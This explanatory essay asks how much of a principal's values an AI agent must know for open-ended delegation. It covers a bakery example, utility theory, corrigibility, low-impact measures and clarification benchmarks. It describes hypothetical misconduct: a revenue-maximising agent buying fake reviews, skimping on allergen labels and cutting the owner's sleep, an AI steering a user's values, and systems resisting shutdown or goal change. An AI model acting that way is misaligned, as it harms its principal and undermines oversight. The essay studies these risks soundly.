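# How much of a person's values an AI agent must know to act for them over long, open-ended tasks

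## Goals, time horizons and what an agent must know about its principal

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to tools, that can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, it can send email, place orders, move money or hire a contractor. The person or organisation it acts for is called the *principal*, a term from economics, where the agent might be a broker, lawyer or shop manager. A *delegated agent* is an AI system that has a goal and the authority to pursue it without the principal approving each step. To act well, it needs some *value knowledge*, meaning knowledge of what the principal cares about and how much of one thing they would give up for another. How much it needs is disputed and depends a good deal on the instruction.

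### Three instructions

The request "Book me a dentist appointment on Tuesday" leaves open the hour, which dentist to use if the usual one is full, how much extra to pay for a slot, and whether a lunch with a friend can move. An agent can settle most of these questions with the principal's calendar and insurance card. If it guesses wrong, the principal gets an inconvenient appointment and has to call to change it.

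The instruction "Grow my bakery business" leaves almost everything open. Growth could mean revenue, profit, customers or a second shop, this quarter or over five years. The owner hasn't said whether she would borrow for it, or whether she still wants to do the baking herself. Many ways of growing would also harm her in ways the instruction doesn't cover. If the agent wins a contract to supply hotels with breakfast rolls, she has to start work at two in the morning instead of four. It could cut the wage bill by changing shifts at a day's notice, and long-serving staff would resent her for it. It could skimp on allergen labels and risk a failed inspection, or buy fifty glowing reviews. All of these raise sales or lower costs, so an agent that knows only the instruction has a reason to do them, even though they put the owner's sleep, staff goodwill, legal safety or reputation at risk. Booking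 a dentist appointment for her would barely affect any of these.

The instruction "Manage my savings for ten years" specifies a time horizon but leaves open how large a fall the saver could tolerate without selling, how much cash to keep accessible, and whether the money is for a house in year four or for old age. The agent also needs to know whether she would refuse to own tobacco shares and whether her brother may borrow from the fund. Finally, it has to decide whether to aim for the highest expected balance or the smallest chance of a bad one, since these goals require different portfolios.

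Profit, sleep and reputation are *attributes*, things the principal cares about that the agent's actions can change. An agent that tracks only the bakery's monthly revenue is pursuing a *proxy objective*, a stated goal that covers only part of what the principal cares about.

A *bounded task* is one whose end point, permitted means and permitted side effects the principal fixes in advance. The dentist booking comes close, because custom forbids some things the principal leaves unstated, such as bribing the receptionist. An *open-ended goal* has no fixed end point or no list of permitted means, and the agent can always pursue it further. The savings instruction is open-ended despite its closing date, because it doesn't list permitted investments and the agent can always try to make more money. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines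 a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion for completion. By that definition, "grow my bakery business" isn't a task, because nobody can check whether the growth is complete.

### Exchange rates, curves and weights

An *exchange rate* is how much of one attribute the principal would give up for a little more of another, in the present situation. Suppose job A pays 12,000 with 20 days off and job B pays 15,000 with 10. Choosing B over A means giving up ten days off for 3,000, so the two offers tie for someone who values a day off at exactly 300, and A is better for anyone who values it more. An agent choosing between these two jobs only has to know whether its principal values a day off at more or less than 300.

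Multi-attribute utility theory extends this to many options at once. Its standard treatment is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. For each attribute the analyst draws a curve that runs from 0 at the worst level on offer to 1 at the best, and that shows how much satisfaction each level in between brings. Each curve then gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1. In the simplest case the score of an option is

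U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where each u is the height of one curve and each w is its weight. Give pay a weight of 0.6 and days off a weight of 0.4, and let both curves be straight lines. Job B has the best pay and the fewest days, so it scores 0.6, and job A scores 0.4. The exchange rate follows from the same numbers. Ten days are worth 0.4, or 0.04 each; 3,000 in pay is worth 0.6, or 0.0002 per unit of money. Dividing one by the other gives 200 per day off, which is below 300, so this person takes B.

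Suppose now that the curve for days off bends, so that the first five extra days, from 10 to 15, bring 70% of the satisfaction and the next five bring 30%. A day off is then worth 280 to someone who has between 10 and 15 of them, and 120 to someone who has between 15 and 20. The exchange rate more than halves, even though the person and the weights stay the same. *Local preferences* are exchange rates and priorities like these, which hold near the present situation or within one domain. A *global value structure* is a consistent ranking of all outcomes the principal could face, across every attribute and situation. A utility function with every curve and weight filled in would provide such a ranking, but it is uncertain whether people have such a function.

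Weights are easy to misread because they depend on the range of options as well as on the person. If the best pay on offer rose to 18,000 and the same person (with straight-line curves again) still valued a day off at 200, the weight on pay would have to go up from 0.6 to 0.75. So an agent that asks "how important is free time to you, out of ten?" can't convert the answer into a choice. In the same formula, the revenue-chasing bakery agent puts a weight of 1 on revenue and 0 on everything else.

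Adding up the scores is only legitimate if the attributes don't interact, and Keeney and Raiffa's test for that uses gambles. Offer the bakery owner two coin tosses. In one, heads brings high profit and loyal staff, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings high profit but the staff walk out, and tails brings poor profit with the staff still loyal. Both tosses give her an even chance of each good thing, so if the scores simply add up she must be indifferent. She may well not be. Loyal staff would see her through a bad year and money would let her rehire, but losing both might finish the shop. Capturing that takes an extra term:

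U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₁₂u₁u₂

With weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, the all-or-nothing toss has an expected score of 0.5 and the split one has 0.6.

The number of extra terms grows quickly with the number of attributes. With six attributes for the bakery (profit, sleep, staff goodwill, legal safety, reputation and time with family), each set at either its best or its worst level, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The all-worst combination scores 0 by definition and the all-best combination scores 1, which leaves 62. If the attributes can interact in any grouping, the agent has to learn all 62 scores, or 2ⁿ − 2 for n attributes. If they don't interact, it needs only five weights, or n − 1 in general, because the weights sum to 1 and the last one follows from the others. An intermediate model, in which a single number governs all the interactions, needs six numbers.

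To set each constant, the analyst has to ask the owner a strange question. He describes one combination, say an excellent reputation with everything else at its worst, and offers a gamble as the alternative, with probability p of everything at its best and otherwise everything at its worst. The combination's score is the p at which she can't choose between the two. Five such questions would be tiresome, and most people wouldn't sit through sixty-two. In either case, the analyst also needs the six curves. Sixty-two questions are enough only if each curve keeps its shape whatever happens to the other attributes. If the value of an extra hour of sleep follows a different curve once the staff have quit, the agent has more to find out.

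### How long agents work now, and on what

Five features of a delegation affect how much an agent must know about its principal's values. The *horizon* is the time over which the agent acts and its actions have effects. *Breadth* is the number of attributes that the agent's available actions can affect. *Stakes* are how much the principal loses if the agent gets an exchange rate wrong. *Reversibility* is how fully the principal can undo an action they object to, and how much effort or money that takes. The *check-in interval* is the time between occasions when the principal can review and correct the agent.

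"Horizon" has other meanings in AI research that are easy to confuse with this one. Chen and colleagues use it for the number of steps a task requires. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR warns that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. An agent could manage a savings account for ten years by making one ten-minute decision a month, so a delegation can have a very long horizon even when each piece of work is short.

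AI agents are finishing long tasks more often. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of research tasks that agents at OpenAI completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from staff choosing better which tasks to delegate. Results also vary by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the same agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

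Tasks that agents can complete reliably are much shorter than those they complete half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from benchmarks to estimate that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes, which is based on its employees' real work.

AI agents are also weak at judgment, which open-ended goals largely require. METR's November update added less clear-cut tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

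People are nevertheless giving agents larger tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 70.2% of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request that would take an experienced person over an hour, and 25.6% had made at least one that would take over eight hours. A model estimated these durations, and making a request doesn't mean Codex completed it. Office workers' fastest-growing uses of Codex were data analysis, research, and documents such as reports and contracts, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Codex can also read a user's calendar and email and write a summary each morning.

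Most current use of agents is closer to a supervised task with a set goal than to open-ended work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities. Outside the AI companies, Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use fell in about a year from 9.8% to 6.3%, which is close to Sunday's share of card payments. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. One of his readers fairly objected that customers' requests also come mainly on weekdays, so a fully autonomous agent's use would dip on Sundays too. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* puts use of tools like Codex below 1% among consumers, compared with 17% inside companies.

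So people now mostly check on agents at short intervals, and someone usually reads the result. But people do delegate open-ended tasks, for instance in experiments that put agents in charge of small businesses, and a bakery owner could give an agent such a task today.

### The dispute

People disagree about whether the agent needs a model of everything she values to act acceptably on that instruction, or only of her local preferences, and about whether it could manage with less than either.

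On the *whole-values* view, an open-ended goal eventually touches everything the principal cares about, so the agent needs something close to her global value structure or it will sacrifice whatever its model omits. People who favour *local preferences with consultation* answer that an agent only ever chooses among the options in front of it, so it needs only the exchange rates between her values near those options, as long as it asks again when the situation changes. Advocates of *bounded tasks* would have her delegate no open-ended goals and break the work into jobs whose ends, means and side effects she has approved. Advocates of *professional duties* point to trustees, lawyers and doctors, who serve near-strangers acceptably because law and professional codes set out what they owe any client. If *values form in the act of deciding*, the principal has no exchange rate yet for an agent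 to learn in many of these choices, because she would work out what she wants only by facing the choice herself.

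## The case that open-ended goals require the principal's whole set of values

The whole-values view comes from people worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argued for it years before a program could run a bakery, and their examples are stranger. The best known is in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time repeatedly until a chosen outcome happens.

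Yudkowsky imagines a pump that makes the futures its user specifies more likely. The user wants to save his elderly mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he picks her out from a photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. So he has to specify that she should be alive, unburnt and preferably not traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog, but he must also decide whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer who tries to save her. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks longer-term and wider wishes are even less safe, because nobody can predict which of their values a plan will affect.

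In a note added in 2024, he wrote that he had never doubted a superintelligence could understand human values. His point was that specifying those values takes a lot of information, which has to be built into the machine's goals.

### The argument in steps

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gave the argument a more technical form. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, claims that a superintelligent system would need detailed information about what people value, and would have to be motivated by it, to do "even simple tasks" safely. Applied to delegation, the reasoning goes like this:

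1. An open-ended goal lets the agent affect almost anything the principal cares about.
2. A strong planner considers far more options than a person would, including ones nobody thought to forbid.
3. Many of the options that score best do so by giving up attributes the goal doesn't mention.
4. To tell an acceptable side effect from a bad one, the agent has to know what the principal values.
5. The further a plan departs from familiar ones, the less the agent can infer from what the principal has said, done or approved before.

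If all five hold, the agent needs something close to the principal's global value structure.

Even simple programs can find options their makers never considered. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that develops designs through variation and selection) to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

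The bakery owner's agent has access to her email, bank account and staff rota, so it can affect her sleep, debts and friendships as well as her sales. Suppose she starts work at four, and each hour earlier would bring in another 50 of profit a day. An agent that maximizes only profit would keep moving her start earlier until the ovens can't take any more dough, because its objective gives no weight to her sleep. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often set the others to extreme values.

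She could forbid starts before three. Soares expects such patches to fail, because the system is still maximising the same number and will turn to the closest option she hasn't forbidden, which might be opening on Sundays.

Her past choices help the agent judge plans similar to ones she has already considered. If she has turned down extra night work before Christmas, the agent can guess how she would feel about starting work at midnight. It can infer much less about whether she would license her name to a frozen-bread factory. Ideally the agent would notice this gap and ask her, but Soares points out that it may not know which gaps matter. He imagines a system learning which human-looking figures are valuable. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation, and asks whether the figures need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

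*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies the worry about unfamiliar plans to language models. The essay critiques the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The essay accepts that these models show a nuanced understanding of human values. But a model can agree with people about what is good in everyday situations and still disagree with them about the results when it searches hard for whatever looks best to it.

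### Keeping the principal in control

Having an agent defer to its user might not reduce how much it needs to know about the user's values. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) uses the word more broadly, for being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. He argues that outside a few simple cases, an agent can't do this without working out what the user values, and that this need grows as the agent becomes more powerful and its decisions reach further into the future.

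His example is a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. The billionaire won't get through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by choosing which pictures go on top. A representative selection seems fairer, or one based on the billionaire's own criteria. But the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows he also likes flattery, so the valet has to decide whether the photos should reflect that. If the billionaire is going senile and wants to choose as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then, the valet also has to decide which version of him to keep in control.

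The problem gets worse if he wants to give the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could steer him towards charities that have low administrative costs, fund medical research or help animals, and any of these would fit his vague ideas.

Armstrong considers two ways to define acceptable influence. The first is to forbid certain methods, such as threats and lies, but this achieves little if the AI could get the same result through an hour of pleasant conversation. The second is to compare the beliefs and values the person ends up with to those they ought to have ended up with. But an AI that can make this comparison already knows most of what it needs to work out the person's values, and Armstrong asks why it shouldn't then simply pursue those values.

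The bakery agent faces the same problem when it asks its principal about the hotel contract. She may sign if the message opens with the yearly profit and decline if it opens with having to wake at half past one, even though both messages can be accurate. But a fair message requires less knowledge than Armstrong's conclusion suggests. The agent has to know that she would want to hear about both profit and sleep, and it can leave the weighing to her. Armstrong allows that an AI might only need to find a range of acceptable outcomes, and he thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful while people work out how to build safe AI.

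The researcher Paul Christiano, whose work Armstrong was criticising, replied that people can judge an AI by what it is trying to do. He also hoped that small faults would shrink over time, because an AI that accepts correction would help its user find them. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected in the comments under Armstrong's essay. An AI might honestly offer to discuss a moral question, but give some kinds of argument too much weight and be very good at explaining them. The user could get honest answers to many questions and still end up convinced of something false. The AI would then defer to the changed user, so nothing would correct either of them. Small errors could add up to a large change in what the user values. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they would want their values to develop, so the AI's own habits might determine how they do.

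Dai's claim is narrower than Armstrong's. Dai described these problems as separate from how to make an AI corrigible, and Christiano agreed but thought them less urgent. The exchange shows that the principal's answers are weaker evidence of what she values if the agent has been shaping her views for years. It doesn't show that the agent must know all of her values before it can consult her.

### Keeping the agent's impact small

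Perhaps the agent could do its job and otherwise leave the world much as it was. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the idea with the Sorcerer's Apprentice: a low-impact agent would fill the cauldron without creating a legion of brooms that flood the house. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

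where u measures progress on the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact by making enormous progress. R compares two forecasts, one with the agent running and one in which a fault kept it from ever starting.

R is hard to define. Every action moves atoms and eventually changes the weather, so an agent that had to avoid all impact couldn't act. Armstrong and Levinstein write that people want "no important impact", and it is hard to say what is important without saying what people care about.

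They do have a way to try. Describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference the agent makes to the probability of any combination of readings:

R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where V is one such combination. Nobody has to care about Io. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of the readings, and for that purpose the method might work without a list of human values. It would do little for the bakery owner. Her lost sleep wouldn't show up in Dhaka's air pressure, and if someone adds her sleep and her staff's goodwill to the measurements, they are listing her values again.

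They also propose collecting a large set of utility functions that covers roughly everything people might care about, and penalising the agent if it makes much difference to any of them. This uses information about values, but nobody has to decide which function is the principal's.

Even with a good R, someone has to set μ. One could start with a very high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step could take the agent from no action to dangerous action, and that there may be no safe setting in between. They suggest exempting particular benefits from the penalty. For example, an AI could recommend one of a thousand stocks to an investor who would otherwise be given a random pick. The AI then only raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway. This works for a single recommendation, but managing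 someone's savings for ten years also involves withdrawals, taxes and crashes, each of which would need its own exemption.

Researchers on side effects have mostly accepted that some knowledge of values is necessary. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, compared an AI whose actions happen to alter the weather with one that deliberately sends a hurricane at an important city, and asked how the two differ, other than that people care about the second. Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects, answered that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what humans want. Yudkowsky was a little more hopeful in a discussion attached to *Low impact*, where he left open that the idea might have an "understandable core". *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a temporary use, in which an AI does laundry and dishes while it learns what people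 value, and only later runs a company.

### How well the steps hold up

Even if an agent can affect everything its principal cares about, it needs to know her trade-offs only among the attributes on which its candidate plans differ. The bakery agent could email the owner's brother, for example, but growing the business rarely gives it a reason to. Yudkowsky is right that nobody can list the relevant attributes in advance, but the agent can check each plan as it comes up, provided it knows enough about what the owner cares about to notice when a plan affects something new.

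Knowing that something matters also takes much less information than knowing its exact weight, but the exact weight sometimes affects the outcome. Suppose each hour of sleep is worth a constant 60 to the owner, the agent believes it is worth 40, and each hour she starts earlier brings in 50. This modest error leads the agent to move her start all the way to midnight, although she would rather have stayed at four.

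For most people, though, each further hour of lost sleep hurts more than the one before. If she puts the harm of the first hour at 30, the second at 80 and the third at 160, she would start only one hour earlier. An agent whose figures were all 30% too high or too low would make the same choice. It can use rough weights if it knows that the harm rises steeply. Soares relies on the opposite assumption, that getting one dimension of value wrong could destroy nearly all the value there is, and he says that defending it is beyond the scope of his paper. Theorems about omitted attributes and about delegation in general make the conditions more precise.

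How hard the agent optimises also matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard. He thinks people should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, and that these can tolerate more error. If the instruction is to make money without breaking the law, the agent can check each action against the law and doesn't need to know how its principal ranks all possible futures. He admits that the two halves of this instruction conflict, because an agent that pursues money more determinedly is more likely to find a loophole in the law.

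The examples behind the argument mostly concern values that nearly everyone shares. Anyone could tell that the Outcome Pump's user wanted his mother alive without knowing anything particular about him. Language models now have much of this shared knowledge, and Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people at MIRI should therefore be more optimistic. Yudkowsky replies that understanding values was never the hard part. An agent whose training rewarded revenue could explain why fake reviews are wrong and still buy them.

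That is a problem of motivation, and learning more about the owner wouldn't solve it. A current agent already knows that customers with allergies need accurate labels, but it has to learn from her whether she would work Sundays, borrow against her house or give up baking to manage a second shop. The hidden-complexity argument is a strong reason to want an agent that cares about ordinary human morality, but a weaker reason to think it needs a complete ranking of her personal preferences.

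The conclusion that an agent needs the principal's whole set of values depends on a planner whose ideas go well beyond anything the principal, or custom, has dealt with. For such a planner the argument is strong, because neither the owner's past choices nor ordinary business practice would be much of a guide. Current agents are less inventive than that, judging by METR's assessment of their evaluation designs. But the harms in the bakery don't require superhuman planning, since human managers already change shifts at a day's notice and buy reviews. A current agent therefore needs a broad list of what the owner cares about, some firm prohibitions and a rough idea of how she would trade one concern against another, which is still a lot more than her instruction contains. It may also need more as it improves. Sales are easier to measure than resentment among the staff, so an agent could get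 better at raising revenue faster than it gets better at noticing what she loses as a result.

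## The case that local preferences and regular consultation are enough

An agent that can ask questions doesn't need to know everything about its principal in advance. It can learn what she wants in the part of her life it is working on, act on that, and ask her when something new comes up. Paul Christiano defended a version of this view in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on two things people might mean by an AI that "learns what I want".

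In the most ambitious version, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It might spend months on subgoals he would never have chosen, because it judged that they would serve him better in the end, and it could keep pursuing his goals after his death. The narrowest version learns the subgoals he is pursuing now. For example, it knows that he wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, or that he wants to fix one bug without creating others. It may correct his mistakes, but only those he would recognise as mistakes.

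Christiano thought ambitious value learning looked very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that they always want a single thing. The AI would also have to extend their preferences to technologies and creatures that don't exist yet. Narrow value learning avoids most of these problems, and he gave three reasons to think it could still accomplish a lot.

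One argument that local preferences are enough is that people have clear instrumental goals, things they want because they help with almost anything else. Examples are gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of the AI systems they use. An AI can use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals without knowing what the resources are for. For a bakery owner, it could build up cash and avoid contracts she can't leave.

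An agent can also help her deliberate better without knowing what she will decide. It might point out that she has counted the hotel's money but forgotten that she would need a second van. Christiano presumes that errors like this work against what a person is trying to do at the time, so an AI can spot them without understanding the person's deepest values. Finally, people can use short-term help to make long-term plans. With a good cash forecast, a list of vacant premises and a draft letter to the bank, the owner can plan a second shop herself.

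Instrumental goals can conflict in a business, which weakens the argument that relies on them. If an investor offers 80,000 for 40% of the bakery, accepting would give the owner more resources but less control. The agent can't decide whether to accept without knowing how much control she would give up for money, so it has to ask her.

Christiano himself made a larger concession about long-term plans. He said that a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better ones than humans can, and that people will eventually want to use them. Correcting easily recognised mistakes won't produce such plans, and he wasn't sure that anything short of the ambitious approach would. The whole-values argument is also strongest for machines this capable, so the two sides disagree mainly about less capable agents.

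In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, describes the narrow kind as producing the behaviour people want in a particular domain, without expecting it to carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. The simplest method is to imitate a person, which limits the AI to that person's performance. An AI that learns from the person's judgments can do better, because people can often recognise good results they couldn't have produced. Shah ranks these systems by the breadth of their domain, from one that learns what food someone likes to one that works out someone's life goals and helps achieve them. When the domain is every possible situation, the system resembles ambitious value learning.

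On Shah's scale, "grow my bakery business" is fairly broad even though it concerns a single shop, because it involves the owner's sleep, debts and friendships. It gets broader whenever the agent finds a new way to grow the business. The local view therefore works only if the agent notices when it is entering an unfamiliar situation, and lets the owner correct it when it fails to notice.

### An agent whose only goal is to be correctable

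Max Harms, who works at MIRI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and shares their fears about superintelligence, would give an AI no values of its own. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose only goal is to help a principal guide, correct and control them. Adding another goal, such as curing cancer, would give a system a reason to resist being switched off that it otherwise wouldn't have, because it couldn't achieve that goal once it was off.

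In their main example, a principal tells the AI to maximise company profits. Before it starts, the AI asks over what period, which methods are off limits and whether it should flag harm to outsiders. It also asks for advice before any irreversible or ambiguous step. When it has to act on a guess, it chooses the action that is easier to undo. Suppose it finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether anyone wants it that way. It closes the door and tells the principal, who can always open it again, whereas food that spoils can't be recovered. This reasoning requires the AI to know that people may mind when food spoils, but not what the principal wants done with the food.

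When the principal tells the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, it must not take the unexpired tins to a food bank, because that would be acting on its own idea of what is good. The principal has to supply all the judgment. In the profits example, the AI still needs to know about the principal's values, and it learns about them from her answers to its questions. If she forgets to mention her staff, it may not learn how much she cares about them until after she sees the new rota.

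The evidence for this proposal is thin. Potham and Harms propose experiments but report no results. Harms told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that the plan was "extremely dangerous" and that slowing AI development would be wiser. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, doubts that the plan would make a superintelligence behave better on an early attempt.

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps the AI's ordinary goal but changes how the AI pursues it. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal at no cost, and acts to maximise that prediction, looking only one step ahead. Because the prediction assumes that changes have been blocked, the AI gains nothing by actually blocking them. Hudson got correctable behaviour this way in simple grid worlds and in language models. A bakery agent built this way would let the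 owner change its goal, but it would have no more information about her sleep.

### When a question is worth asking

A correctable agent still has to decide when to interrupt. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of clarification during long tasks, traces the standard rule to decision theory from the 1950s and 1960s. In its simplest form, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer would change its choice, L is the loss that the change would avoid, and c is the cost of interrupting.

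Suppose a café offers to buy extra bread from a bakery on twelve Saturdays, for a total profit of 600. The bakery's owner would have to start an hour earlier each time. Her agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she would put the harm of each early start at 20, and a 30% chance that she would put it at 100. The order is worth 600 − 240 = 360 to her in the first case and 600 − 1,200 = −600 in the second. Without asking, the agent should accept, because the expected value is 0.7 × 360 − 0.3 × 600 = 72, compared with 0 for declining. If it asks, there is a 30% chance that her answer will lead it to decline and save her 600, so asking is worth 0.3 × 600 = 180. If she would put the harm of an interruption at 20, the agent should ask. For a single Saturday with a profit of 50, asking would be worth only 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the agent should accept without asking.

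In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language-model agents. Before asking each question, the agent imagines the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and compares the average result with the best it could achieve by acting now. The tests included medical diagnosis, online shopping and predicting which of three flights a user would prefer. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

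Sometimes it is less trouble for the agent to act and let the user correct it than to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also compares asking with this option. On household planning tasks with a simulated user, its agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did about six percentage points better than always asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

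The burden of an interruption also depends on what else the principal is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. When an agent has a question, it can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no agent can work out the best order from its own task alone. In simulations, coordinating the questions cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

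### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The rule only helps if the agent realises there is something to ask about. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by deleting one or two pieces of information from long tasks that agents could otherwise make good progress on. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real code, and jobs that involve choosing among many software tools. The deleted information concerned the goal (what to produce), the constraints (such as a budget), the inputs (which file to use) or the context (who "the team" is). The researchers then ran agents on each version several times to see whether the gap mattered. They kept 285 versions, including 121 in which agents consistently failed.

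The agents could put questions to a simulated user who knew what was missing. How often they did so varied widely:

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

*Share of runs in which the agent asked the user at least one question, from Pu and colleagues.*

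Asking the user helped, but usually not enough to restore a model's original score. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version within three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions without the user's help and 78% with it. Only GPT-5.2 regained its original score on any benchmark, rising from 69% to 91% on code repair. However, a language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Some of the low rates in the table are harmless, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete code repairs without help and gained nothing from asking.

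Vague wording could be worse than a missing detail. When the researchers replaced a file name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess, but deleting the name entirely sometimes made the gap obvious. The word "grow" is vague in the same way. Agents also responded to how their instructions described the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the user was waiting to answer. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and its average progress on the tasks fell from 64.9% to 56.0%.

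These models are about a year old, but newer ones also guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that pick out items on websites for a user. It examines 78 runs in which the agent ended up with the right item after an ambiguous request, so success rates alone would not show whether it had guessed. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request were still open, and in only three did it get a clarifying answer first.

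*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether agents ask for permission. Most of its 156 scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. For instance, a user asks for a tidier downloads folder, and the agent either moves a thumbnail to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. All ten models were less willing to go ahead when they couldn't undo the action, by 17 to 63 percentage points. But every model asked less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it judged a described action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

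When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, the models followed them at least 97% of the time. So the bakery owner could get much of the consultation she wants by writing "ask before you change anyone's hours", if she thinks of it. She would have to choose the rules herself, because people disagree about when an agent should ask. The three students who labelled the scenarios all agreed on only 79 of the 156.

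The bakery case is harder than most of these tests. In LHAW, the simulated user knows the right answer for each gap, but the bakery's owner may not know how much sleep she would give up for the hotel contract until she has tried it.

### What people do when agents ask

Most of the data on real users comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software vendor Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted in 7.1%. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), compared with 13% for clarifying a vague request and 11% for seeking approval. Anthropic cautions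 that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

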